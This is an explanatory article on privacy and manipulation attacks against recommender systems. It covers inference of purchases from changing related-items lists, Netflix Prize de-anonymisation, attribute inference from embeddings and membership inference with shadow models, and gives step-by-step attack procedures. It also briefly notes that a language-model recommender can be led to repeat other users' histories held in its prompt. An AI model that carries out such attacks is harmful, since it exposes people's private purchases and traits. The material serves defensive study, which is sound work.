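# Securing recommender and personalisation systems against data leaks and manipulation

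## How recommenders use personal data and where they can be attacked

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that ranks items for a person using data about that person and other people. Shops use recommenders to choose products, streaming services to choose films and songs, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe one built for LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members. Recommenders rely on interactions, which are recorded events between a user and an item, such as a purchase, a rating or a click. Some interactions are opinions that people volunteer, like star ratings. Others are records of behaviour. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, list purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements, which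 a service can collect even when users are unwilling to rate items.

Recommendation lists depend on people's interactions, which creates two security problems. Someone who studies the lists may learn about the people whose interactions shaped them. On most services, anyone can also open an account and add interactions, so someone with a motive can manipulate the lists. Both problems come from the same arithmetic, which the example of a very small shop can show.

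### A ranked list, worked by hand

Collaborative filtering recommends items based on patterns in many users' interactions, without needing to know what the items are. The older alternative relies on descriptions of the items. Koren and colleagues give the example of Pandora, an internet radio service whose trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering avoids that labour and is generally more accurate, but it works poorly for new users and products.

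Matrix factorisation is the standard textbook form of it, and supplied most of the predictors in Koren and colleagues' winning entries to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The table shows an example shop with four customers and four products. The cells hold the star ratings the customers have given so far, and the bracketed pairs of numbers are explained below.

| | Tent (2, 0) | Stove (1.5, 0.5) | Novel (1, 2) | Poems (0, 2) |
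|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4 | – | 1 |
| Ben (0.5, 2) | 1 | – | 5 | 4 |
| Chloe (2, 1) | 4 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Dev (2, 0) | 4 | – | – | – |

Each pair of numbers is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a user or an item inside the model. Real models use longer lists (20 to 100 numbers in Koren and colleagues' account), but this example uses two, picked by hand to keep the sums round. The first number tracks an interest in the outdoors and the second an interest in reading. Nobody supplies those labels, and in a real model many of the numbers have no meaning that a person could name.

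The predicted rating is the dot product of the two embeddings: multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. For Ana and the stove that is 2.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4, which matches the rating Ana gave. For Dev the stove scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, the novel scores 2 and the poems score 0. Dev already owns the tent, so the shop leaves it out, sorts the rest and shows a top-K list, the K highest-ranked items. With K = 2, Dev sees the stove and then the novel. (Working systems add corrections to the dot product, for example for customers who rate harshly.)

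The embeddings come from training. The computer searches for numbers that make the following total as small as possible, summed over the filled cells only:

(rating − dot product)² + λ × (squared length of the user's embedding + squared length of the item's embedding)

The λ term penalises large numbers, which stops the model from fitting the few known ratings too closely. For example, Dev has rated only the tent, whose second number is zero, so that rating doesn't affect the second number in Dev's embedding, and the penalty keeps it at zero.

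One common training method adjusts the embeddings slightly after each rating. Ben gave the novel 5 and the model predicts 4.5, an error of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, the update adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.5, 2) to the novel's embedding, which moves from (1, 2) to (1.025, 2.1). Dev's predicted rating for the novel rises from 2 to 2.05. Ben's rating has changed a number used to choose what Dev sees, even though the two have never met. Someone who could track such changes closely enough might be able to trace them back to Ben. An attacker could also deliberately move the novel up Dev's list by opening fifty accounts with ratings like Ben's, which would be a small-scale form of data poisoning.

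### Where the personal data sits

Matrix factorisation encodes personal data in the model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the result as two embedding tables, in which each row represents one user or one product. A user's row contains no purchase records, but anyone who has both tables can multiply it by the product rows to predict that user's taste for every product.

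An item-to-item recommender replaces that row with a table of similarities between items, based on how likely the same customer is to buy both. The tent's page then shows a list with a heading such as "Customers who bought this item also bought". Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, called this the dominant form of collaborative filtering and noted that its lists are typically public. Dev's purchases still affect the table because each one adds to the counts behind it. So far, Ana is the only customer with both a tent and a stove. If Dev buys a stove, that count rises from one to two. In a large shop, one purchase has little visible effect when both products are bestsellers bought by thousands, but a much clearer one when they are obscure.

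Sequential recommenders predict a person's next action from the ordered history of their interactions. Training leaves some of this personal data in the model's parameters, and the system also reads the history itself every time it serves a request. LinkedIn's model takes in up to 1,000 of a member's most recent post impressions, each paired with the member's response, from a fast-lookup database. *MUSE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertising system at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, that fetches up to 100,000 past actions per user from remote storage when a request arrives, then picks out the ones most relevant to each candidate product.

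Recommender operators have a commercial incentive to use longer histories. The Taobao system raised click-through by 12.6% over a predecessor that read 5,000 actions, but it also changed the method, so not all of the gain can be attributed to length. In an offline comparison that varied only length, going from 5,000 to 100,000 actions improved the ranking score by 0.38%, which was apparently worthwhile at Taobao's scale. The security consequence of longer histories is that a large, detailed record has to stay online and quick to read.

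Recommenders built on language models can put personal data in a fourth place, the prompt, which is the text the model receives with each request. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a design in which a program called a prompt composer takes a few users' histories from a database and writes them into the prompt as worked examples, each with the recommendations that went with it, before the model answers for the current customer. Ana's history can therefore appear in plain words in the request that produces Dev's list, even if no one ever trained the model on her data. LinkedIn tried a language-model ranker that received each member's history as text, which took tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that such models process) per member. The ranker never beat the existing system online, and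 LinkedIn's engineers shipped the sequential model instead.

### The path of one purchase

Suppose Dev buys the stove the shop recommended. At collection, the website logs the account, the product and the time, and passes the order to the seller. At training, the model learns from Dev's purchase along with everyone else's, and its parameters shift slightly. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily, starting from the previous parameters, so an old interaction can still influence the model after that day's data is gone. Storage then holds the purchase in several forms: the order record, the entry in Dev's history, and its contribution to the similarity and embedding tables.

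Serving begins when Dev next opens the site. A large catalogue is too big to score in full, so a first stage cuts it to a manageable set, about a thousand items at Taobao, and the heavier ranking model scores those against Dev's history. The site then displays the results, which is the step outsiders see. Dev gets a new top-K list, and the stove may have moved up on the tent's public page.

Five parties matter in this process: the public, another customer, a seller, an insider (an employee or contractor with access rights) and the server operator (the shop or a cloud company, depending on who runs the machines).

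| Step | Who can observe the purchase | Who can alter it or its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The seller; insiders with access to order logs; the server operator; the public and other customers, if Dev posts a review | Insiders and the server operator directly; other customers by adding interactions of their own; sellers by rewriting product titles and descriptions |
| Training | Insiders who run the training jobs; the server operator | The same people directly; customers and sellers only through data they supplied earlier |
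| Storage | Insiders with database rights; the server operator | The same people |
| Serving | Insiders who can read live requests or their logs; the server operator | The same people; in a language-model system, also sellers whose product text goes into the prompt |
| Display | The public and other customers, as faint traces in public lists and in their own recommendations | Insiders who set display rules; the server operator |

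Encrypted storage and strict access rights can remove some of these parties from the middle rows. They cannot remove the public from the display step, because the service exists to show lists. A shop also cannot easily close the collection step to strangers, though it can make entry more expensive. Calandrino and colleagues observed that a fake user can add ratings easily, while fake purchases cost more.

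### What an attacker wants, sees and already knows

According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals by the property they try to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. The more common term for privacy in computer security is confidentiality. For a recommender, confidentiality means nobody learns more about a person's interactions than the service has agreed to show them. Integrity means rankings follow from genuine interactions and the operator's own rules. Availability means usable lists keep arriving on time. LinkedIn, for example, allows only a few hundred milliseconds per request.

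Most published attacks on integrity try to promote or demote a particular item. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) also uses fake user profiles, but tries to make the system less fair. Attacks on integrity and availability overlap, because enough junk data makes a service's recommendations worthless even while the service keeps running.

The two main levels of attacker access are black-box and white-box. An attacker with black-box access sees only the system's outputs, which for a shop are usually top-K lists. An attacker with white-box access can also see the system's internals, above all its parameters. Papers define the boundary slightly differently. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts even the numerical scores behind a list as white-box information, so under its definition an attack that needs those scores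 is not black-box. It describes real-world access to parameters as exceedingly rare, which is fair for outsiders, but an insider or server operator may have white-box access as part of the job.

A black-box attacker can still prepare by training a local stand-in for the target and testing attacks on it, or by querying the target and adjusting. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes an attacker who has some share of the training data and collects product descriptions by browsing or with a web crawler. This attacker injects only a limited number of fake profiles, each with a few interactions, to avoid attracting attention. Other attackers inject nothing. In their main attacks, which were passive, Calandrino and colleagues watched public lists over time, as any internet user could.

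Such an observer also needs auxiliary information, meaning what the attacker already knows about the target, such as some of the target's purchases. Calandrino and colleagues count an attack as successful when it reveals transactions that this information did not include. Auxiliary information is not hard to find. Their examples of sources are public reviews marked "verified purchase", playlists embedded in blogs, and favourite books on a Facebook profile. Much of this lies outside the recommender's control, so a shop that assumes attackers start with no information will underestimate them.

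Attacks of this kind produce guesses, and two rates describe how good those guesses are. The rates matter most for membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a given person or interaction was in a model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags.

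Suppose a clinic trains a recommender on 1,000 patients, and an attacker has a list of 100,000 local residents that includes them. An attack with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 800 patients and 4,950 other people, so only about one in seven of the people flagged is a patient. A second attack finds just 10% of the patients but has a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it flags 100 patients and about 10 other people. The second attack is far more dangerous to the patients it finds, because the attacker can trust the result. This is why He and colleagues, in their survey, stress how attacks perform at low false positive rates.

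### Breach and inference

In a breach, someone copies stored records. A thief who downloads the order database gets Dev's purchase, its date and probably an address. In an inference, someone deduces records from outputs the service lets them see. An observer might know that Dev owns a tent and some unusual camping gear. If the stove climbs the related-items lists of all those products in the same week, the observer may conclude that Dev bought one. Calandrino and colleagues made much the same distinction between their own work, which used only the lists an algorithm computed from customers' records, and the re-identification of "anonymised" datasets, where the attacker starts with the records themselves.

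Encryption, access rights and prompt deletion make breaches harder and limit how much data they expose. An inference attack deduces personal data from the system's outputs, so it breaks no access rule and may look like ordinary browsing in the server logs. To limit it, the operator has to show less or make the outputs depend less on any one person, and either change can make the recommendations worse. Stolen records are normally taken as fact, whereas the reliability of an inferred purchase depends on the attack's error rates.

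Some incidents involve both a breach and inference. A thief who copies the embedding tables has committed a breach, but gets only vectors such as Dev's (2, 0) and must still infer the stove from that vector. With a language-model recommender, a customer who gets the model to repeat the examples in its prompt can obtain another user's complete stored history through the public interface, without breaking into the database.

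## What recommendations and embeddings reveal about individuals

A single look at a related-items list reveals little, but Calandrino and colleagues showed in 2011 that tracking the list over time can reveal individual purchases, because one customer occasionally causes a change in it.

### From a changing list to a purchase

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects some items that the target owns, for instance from the target's public reviews.
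2. The attacker saves the related-items list of each of those items, again and again, for weeks or months.
3. The attacker compares successive snapshots and notes every other item that entered a list or climbed it.
4. Each of those items gets a score. The simplest score is the number of known items in whose lists it rose during the same period.
5. If the score reaches a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target acquired the item in that period.

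Suppose Dev's shop has grown, and Dev has publicly reviewed a bat detector, a folding kayak and an accordion. On Tuesday Dev buys a book about living with diabetes and tells nobody. This raises the number of customers who own the book from fifteen to sixteen. The shop calculates the similarity of two products by dividing the number of customers who bought both by √(buyers of one × buyers of the other). This is cosine similarity for yes-or-no purchase data, and Calandrino and colleagues used it in their own simulated shop.

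| Known item | Buyers | Of whom own the book | Similarity to the book | Book's place in the item's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat detector | 25 | 1 → 2 | 0.052 → 0.100 | 31st → 9th |
| Folding kayak | 36 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.042 | absent → 38th |
| Accordion | 49 | 1 → 2 | 0.037 → 0.071 | 44th → 17th |

The attacker sees only the last column. The book has risen in all three lists overnight, so it scores 3. This meets the threshold of 3, so the attacker infers that Dev bought it. Someone else could have caused the same changes only if they owned a bat detector, a folding kayak and an accordion, and few people own all three.

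One purchase barely changes the similarity between two bestsellers. Suppose the known item is a tent with 10,000 buyers and the hidden purchase is a novel. Dev is the novel's 10,000th buyer, and 400 people already own both items. Dev's purchase raises that count to 401 and the similarity from 0.0400 to 0.0401. That probably won't change the list, and other customers' purchases will have changed the similarity by more than that on the same day.

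Against real systems, an attacker needs a better score than a simple count. Calandrino and colleagues gave more weight to known items that were obscure or came from different genres, and less to items that usually go together. Most Netflix customers who watched the first season of *The Office* also watched the second, so a film that climbs the lists of both gives the attacker little more evidence than a film that climbs one. On Amazon, buying A after B changes the lists in the same way as buying B after A. The sales rank can help show which was bought last, because it tends to jump for whichever item has just sold.

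### How well the attack worked

Calandrino and colleagues judged the attack by its yield (how many inferences it produces) and its accuracy (what share of them are correct). A higher threshold raises accuracy but lowers yield.

The researchers got their strongest result from Hunch, a recommendation site that asked users multiple-choice questions about themselves. Hunch let anyone download the covariance between every pair of answers (a measure of how strongly the two go together), which is much more information than a shop displays. Five volunteers each answered 20 questions, and the researchers treated 15 of each person's answers as known and 5 as secret. When tuned for accuracy, the attack inferred a third of the secret answers and made no errors. That is only about eight of 25 answers, too few to establish that the error rate is near zero.

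LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, showed only ranked lists of related books and some counts. The researchers knew 200 books from each of three very active users and watched this data for four months. They could make 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 per user at 90%. Inferences were often wrong because a larger collection that contained everything the target owned had added the book, rather than the target. Public libraries with accounts on the site were a particular problem.

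A larger test used an item-to-item recommender much like Amazon's and the film ratings of 10,000 Netflix users. The simulated attacker knew a random half of each user's history and targeted only users with at least 100 known ratings, about 16% of the sample. At 90% accuracy, the attack recovered 4.5% of the ratings these users made in a month, and at 80% accuracy it recovered 7.5%. Accurate inference would have been difficult with all 460,000 users in the data, because there were only 17,770 films and most pairs of popular films gained dozens of shared ratings a day. Customers of a large service with a small catalogue are therefore safer than these figures suggest, but this may not be true for a small specialist shop.

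Amazon's purchase records are private, so the researchers could check an inference only by seeing whether the customer later reviewed the item. They watched lists for about 500 active reviewers for a month and made 290,182 inferences, 787 of them supported by five or more known items. In one case, an old R&B album jumped from below 70,000th to above 15,000th in the sales ranking as it rose in the lists of three items a customer had reviewed, and within two months she reviewed the album too. Three such anecdotes make the attack on Amazon plausible but don't establish its accuracy rate. All of these measurements describe the sites as they were around 2011, so an operator today would have to test its own lists.

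An attacker can also exploit personal recommendations by opening fake accounts. Calandrino and colleagues described how this works against user-based collaborative filtering, in which the system finds the k customers most similar to each customer and recommends what they bought. The attacker opens k fake accounts and gives each one the same set of items that the target owns. About eight items are enough among hundreds of thousands of users, because hardly anyone else will own all eight. Each fake account's nearest neighbours are then the other k − 1 fakes and the target. The fakes own only those eight items, so any other item the system recommends to them must have come from the target.

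This version requires knowledge of the algorithm, and it costs money on a site where only purchases count. Where users can edit their histories, though, the attacker can point the same accounts at a new target. (Fake accounts that try to change what other people see are a different attack, with a different remedy.)

### Re-identification and the Netflix Prize

In re-identification, an attacker who already has records with the names removed works out whose they are. The best-known case began in October 2006, when Netflix published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers for its contest and replaced each name with a number. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably in the data.

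Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that individual subscribers could be identified in the anonymised ratings Netflix had published. Their algorithm takes a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates, and compares them with every record. Each matching film adds to a record's score, with a weight of 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated the film), so a film with 100 raters counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm accepts the top record only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match. This threshold is needed because Netflix had published the records of less than an eighth of its subscribers, and the target might not be among them.

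Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who was right about six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular could single out 84%. Eighty percent of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

For those percentages, the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records and added errors. They also tested real outside information by comparing the dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users. Two users matched very strongly, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the identities, and the sample was too small to estimate how many people an attacker could find this way. But one of the two matching Netflix records contained ratings that the user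 had not posted on IMDb, including some for films with political, religious and gay themes.

Netflix announced a second contest in 2009 anyway. The new data was to include subscribers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, according to CITP Blog's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, objected that autumn. Netflix was also sued, according to TheWrap's *Whoops! Netflix Gets Caught by FTC, Cancels Contest*, and dropped the plan in March 2010.

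Mithal (2010), the FTC official who closed the inquiry, wrote that Netflix had promised to share any future dataset only with researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use. The FTC made no finding on whether Netflix had broken the law. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), the two researchers called the end of the contest a sad day and wrote that they had expected any second release to have better protection, for example by including only customers who opted in.

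Purchases exposed by a shop's related-items lists are harder to protect than Netflix's dataset. Netflix could keep the dataset private and go on recommending films as before, but the shop's lists are themselves the recommendations customers see.

### Age and gender from embeddings and lists

Attribute inference means deducing a personal characteristic, such as age or gender, from data that does not state it. It works on recommenders because tastes differ on average between groups. Users with similar histories get similar embeddings during training, so a user's embedding can carry information about gender even if the service never asked for it.

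In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately an attacker could infer users' gender and age from their embeddings. They assumed the attacker has the embeddings and knows the true attributes of 80% of the users. The attacker trains a small neural network on those users and applies it to the other 20%. On MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of a million film ratings, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.75 for gender, depending on the recommender. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate over the groups, so guessing scores 0.50 regardless of how many men or women there are. For three age groups, where guessing scores 0.33, the attack reached 0.57 to 0.62. On LFM-2B, a music dataset, the attack on age did no better than chance, so the risk depends a lot on the data.

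Top-K lists seem to reveal less. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) predicted gender on MovieLens-1M from each user's top 20 recommendations with 71% accuracy. But roughly seven in ten users in that dataset are men, so guessing "male" every time would do about as well. Accuracy rose to 76% when the attacker also had the viewing records of most other users. The age results were more informative. The best attack picked the correct one of seven age groups 47% of the time.

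Feng and colleagues also built a defence. During training, it pulls the embeddings of different groups, for example men and women, towards a common distribution so that a classifier cannot tell them apart. Most attacks fell to about chance, and ranking quality dropped by about 6% on average. No attacker could beat guessing if the two distributions were identical, but training only approximates this. In one test on Last.fm data, the attack on gender still scored 0.64, down from 0.73. Each attribute needs its own defence, and the operator has to know users' genders to hide them.

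### Item embeddings made from text

Many recommenders now use a language model to turn item descriptions into embeddings, which companies often share with outside suppliers. Sharing them can look safe because nobody can read a film title in a list of several hundred numbers. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested whether it is, using films from MovieLens and books from GoodReads.

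Their attack is simple. The attacker takes a public catalogue, runs its titles or descriptions through the language model the service used, and finds the entry whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the leaked one. The attacker has to know which model that is, but in a preliminary experiment the researchers could pick the right one from a set of candidates, which suggests that keeping the model's name secret would not help much.

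The attack was scored by mean reciprocal rank. An item scores 1 if the correct answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the attack's score is the average over all items. Because an item scores at most 1/2 when the first guess is wrong, an average of m means that the proportion of items with a correct first guess is between 2m − 1 and m.

When embeddings of 5,000 films covered both title and plot, an attacker who had only a list of titles scored between 0.91 and 0.99 across six language models. Even the lowest score means that the attacker's first guess was right for at least 82% of films. The attack also worked without any shared text. When the embeddings covered only the plot and the attacker used descriptions written separately by another language model, the scores were 0.61 to 0.73 for films and 0.33 to 0.61 for books.

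Film embeddings become a privacy risk when a supplier holds them together with a table of ratings by numbered users. Suppose an attacker knows that the target gave one film 5 stars and another 2. For each user in the table, the attacker finds the 5-star item most similar to the first film and the 2-star item most similar to the second, and adds the two similarities. The user with the highest total is the best guess for the target. Beková and Alves found that this guess improved rapidly as the number of known films grew, and that a small number was often enough. The attack is much the same as the one on the Netflix data, and removing the titles from the items did little to stop it.

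As a countermeasure, the researchers had a language model rewrite the film descriptions without titles, actors, directors or other identifying names. Scores for attackers with only titles fell to between 0.06 and 0.17. Attackers with their own descriptions still scored 0.32 to 0.51, equivalent to ranking the right film second or third every time, and could still re-identify users. The rewriting also made the recommender worse at predicting ratings and ranking films by user preference. It is a poor defence for a service whose suppliers can look up plot summaries.

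### A correct guess about a pregnancy

Suppose Ana is pregnant and has told no one. She buys folic acid, ginger sweets and a larger pair of jeans, and the shop recommends prams because earlier customers who bought these things often bought a pram a few months later. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, list the inference of pregnancy from shopping records as a privacy problem separate from de-anonymisation. It is less clear whether such an inference counts as a data leak.

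One way to tell a leak from a prediction is to ask whether someone could still learn the secret if the system held no record of it. Dev's case was a leak, because if he had bought the diabetes book elsewhere, the lists would not have changed and the attacker would have found nothing. The shop's guess about Ana is a prediction, because it has no record of her pregnancy and would make the same guess from her three purchases even if her data had never been used in training. Calandrino and colleagues made the same distinction. Their attack fails if the target isn't in the database, and it works better when nobody else in the database resembles the target. Predictions about Ana, by contrast, get better the more customers resemble her.

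Calandrino and colleagues compared their attack with a statistical predictor on Hunch, giving both the same known answers for eight simulated users. The attack got 74% of the hidden answers right, compared with 34% for the predictor. In the Netflix simulation, the typical film that the attack recovered ranked outside the top 1,000 on a predictor's list for that user.

The shop's prediction can harm Ana as much as a leak would, because the shop knows something she wanted to keep to herself, but this harm needs a different remedy. Slower updates would protect Dev but not Ana. The same is true of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change an algorithm's outputs, and deleting Ana from the training set wouldn't help her either. To protect her, the shop would have to stop predicting pregnancy or acting on the prediction, leave the revealing purchases out of her profile,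 or ask her first. It should also consider who sees the recommendations. If a flatmate notices the prams on a shared tablet, the shop has leaked its guess, even though no purchase record got out.

An attacker who infers someone's gender from a stolen embedding combines that person's data with patterns learned from other people. Securing the embedding table protects against theft, but it doesn't limit what the shop itself may infer.

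### Limits on public lists

Several design measures follow directly from the way the attack on lists works.

| Measure | Why it helps | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower or batched updates | Mixes one purchase with others before the list changes | Lists miss sudden shifts, such as a surge in demand for an obscure book | A rare item may have one buyer per batch |
| Shorter lists | One purchase mostly reshuffles the bottom of a list | Fewer niche suggestions, and less exposure for their sellers | Rare items, where one purchase can reach the top |
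| No exact counts or scores | Hides a change from one shared buyer to two | Little for shoppers; outside developers lose data | Changes in rank |
| Minimum number of buyers | Removes the lists on which one person has most effect | New and niche products get no list | The moment an item crosses the minimum |
| Fewer links between genres | Protects people with unusual combinations of interests | Surprising but useful suggestions disappear | Purchases within a genre |

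Calandrino and colleagues encountered several of these measures at once on Last.fm, a music service. It normally updated its lists about once a month, tended not to publish any for unpopular tracks, and rescaled its similarity scores. During their six-month experiment it made only one update, after about four months. For one user they describe, they could make 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21%. The attack was much less effective than on LibraryThing but still revealed some information. Last.fm changed its algorithm in the same update, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the delay.

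Batches would probably work better if the shop defined them by number of purchases rather than by time. A weekly update gives little protection when a book sells one copy a week, whereas waiting for twenty new buyers mixes Dev with nineteen others. However, the book's list may then stay out of date for months. An attacker can also undermine either kind of minimum by using fake accounts for the other nineteen buyers, so the minimum has to be high enough, or the purchases expensive enough, to deter this.

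Limits on automated access provide less protection than they appear to. Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day per developer key, while the attack needed at most 2,500 a day per target, and an attacker could easily get more keys. Opt-outs often fail to prevent leaks too. Amazon let customers exclude a purchase from their own recommendations, but Dev would need a way to keep the book out of everyone else's.

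Another defence is to add random noise to the lists. In a comment on the Calandrino and colleagues blog post about the attack, Calandrino agreed that this would make inference harder. A cleverer attack might still succeed, though. If the system adds fresh noise for every request, an attacker can also ask repeatedly and average the answers. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, point out that the noise therefore has to grow with the number of queries, which can make the recommendations unusable.

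## Membership inference and how it works

Membership inference starts with a candidate, such as a person with a known history or one suspected purchase, whereas the attack on related-items lists recovers purchases that the attacker did not know about. It is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the candidate was not in the training data. The attacker computes a score from the recommender's outputs and classifies the candidate as a member if the score passes a threshold.

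### What counts as a member

In their survey, He and colleagues define membership at three levels. At the user level, Dev is a member if the recommender trained on Dev's history. At the interaction level, the candidate is one record, such as Dev's purchase of the stove. The third level applies to social recommenders, which learn from friendships and follows as well as purchases. The tie between Ana and Chloe is a member if the training data included it. (With a language-model recommender, the candidate may also be in the prompt, which calls for different attacks.)

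Membership means that a record is in the model's training data, which is easy to confuse with other things an attacker might infer. Suppose Dev's shop retrains its model every Sunday, and Dev buys a head torch on a Tuesday. By Wednesday, Dev has bought a head torch. Dev also likes head torches, which anyone could have guessed from the tent and the stove. But the purchase is not yet in the training data, so an attack that outputs "member" on Wednesday is wrong.

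Operators also deliberately leave some genuine interactions out of training. In *RecPS*, a method for scoring privacy risk, He, Gu and Chen (2025) held back every user's two most recent interactions to tune and test their recommenders. Other customers may have opted out of training. Dev may therefore have bought the torch even if a "non-member" result is correct. A correct "member" result shows that the operator holds a record of the purchase. If Dev buys the same gas canister every month, though, the result may not show which purchase was recorded.

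Preference is harder to separate from membership. A model may rank the torch highly even if it never trained on Dev's purchase, just as the shop could guess Ana's pregnancy from what other customers bought. Social ties pose a similar problem, since two people can be friends even if their link was not in the training data.

### When membership is worth knowing

Revealing membership does the most harm when the training data covers a group people would not want to be linked with. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender for treatment plans, and anyone whose data helped to train such a system is very probably a patient.

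An attacker learns much less from user-level membership at a large shop. If the shop's training data includes 90% of the adults in a town, a perfectly reliable attack raises the attacker's confidence that Dev is a customer from 90% to 100%. For a clinic that treats 1% of the town, the same attack raises it from 1% to 100%. Single interactions at the shop can still be sensitive, and some are much more sensitive than others, as in the survey's contrast between treatment for HIV and treatment for flu.

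Membership inference also has legitimate uses. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* that people could use it to check whether a company had trained on their data. The paper also presents the first membership inference attack on a recommender.

### The first attack on a recommender

Earlier attacks targeted classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and output a confidence score. A classifier tends to fit its training examples more closely than new ones, so an unusually high score suggests that an example was in the training data. A shop's customers see only a ranked list without confidence scores, so Zhang and colleagues used the list itself to infer membership. If a recommender was trained on someone's history, its list should resemble that history. If it has no data on the person, it typically recommends bestsellers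 instead.

Their attack has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a set of ratings that covers the whole catalogue and factorises it, which gives a vector for every item.
2. For each user, the attacker averages the vectors of the items in the user's history, averages the vectors of the recommended items, and subtracts the second average from the first.
3. The attacker builds a shadow model, a recommender that imitates the target. Because the attacker chooses its training data, the attacker knows which users are members. Members get personalised lists from it and non-members get the most popular items.
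4. The attacker trains a classifier, here a small neural network, on the shadow model's difference vectors, labelled "member" or "non-member". The attacker then applies it to the difference vector of someone who uses the real service.

In Dev's shop, the tent's vector is (2, 0) and the stove's is (1.5, 0.5), so Dev's history averages (1.75, 0.25). If the shop trained on that history, it might recommend a lantern at (1.8, 0.2) and a rucksack at (1.6, 0.4). Their average is (1.7, 0.3), so the difference from Dev's history is only (0.05, −0.05). If the shop had no data on Dev, it might show two bestsellers, the novel at (1, 2) and the poems at (0, 2), and the difference would be (1.25, −1.75). The classifier learns from many such cases which differences indicate a member.

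Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2. The member has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1, when every member scores higher than every non-member.

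An attack can have a high AUC and still identify nobody reliably. If 5% of non-members score higher than every member and the other 95% score lower than every member, the AUC is 0.95. But any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 5% would catch no members.

The table gives the AUC of the attack on Amazon Digital Music, a dataset of product reviews. The shadow model's data came from the same source as the target's. The latent factor model is a form of matrix factorisation, and the neural model is neural collaborative filtering, which replaces the dot product with a neural network.

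| Shadow model | Item-to-item target | Latent factor target | Neural target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-to-item | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.750 |
| Latent factor | 0.843 | 0.775 | 0.554 |
| Neural | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.987 |

The highest AUC, 0.987, came from attacking a neural recommender with a neural shadow model. The same shadow model was useless against the other two targets. A mismatched shadow model did less harm to the attack on Last.fm data, where using a neural one against an item-to-item recommender lowered the AUC from 0.939 (0.929 in the paper's introduction) to 0.827. Knowing the target's algorithm did not always help, because the latent factor target was easier to attack with an item-to-item shadow model than with a latent factor one.

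When the attacker had neither the right algorithm nor similar data, results varied widely. A shadow model trained on Last.fm data scored 0.710 against a film recommender, while one trained on Amazon data scored only 0.547 against a Last.fm recommender.

The length of the recommendation list also mattered. The main experiments gave the attacker 100 recommendations per user, more than many services show at once. In one setting on MovieLens-1M, cutting the list to 20 reduced the attack's AUC from 0.998 to 0.764.

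Zhang and colleagues also tried clustering, which sorts the difference vectors into two groups without a shadow model or labelled examples. This partly separated members from non-members, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.81 on the Last.fm and film data. However, every member in these tests received a personalised list and every non-member received bestsellers, so the attack may have been separating the two types of list. Researchers therefore dispute what such results prove about training data.

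### Attacks with a poor imitation or none

An attacker rarely knows a service's algorithm or has data similar to the service's. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Learning for Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tried to make the attack work under these conditions and identified two sources of error. First, the shadow model's difference vectors are distributed differently from the target's, so a classifier trained on the shadow model's vectors may fail on the target's. Second, the attacker's item vectors differ from the target's, so each difference vector is an estimate of uncertain quality.

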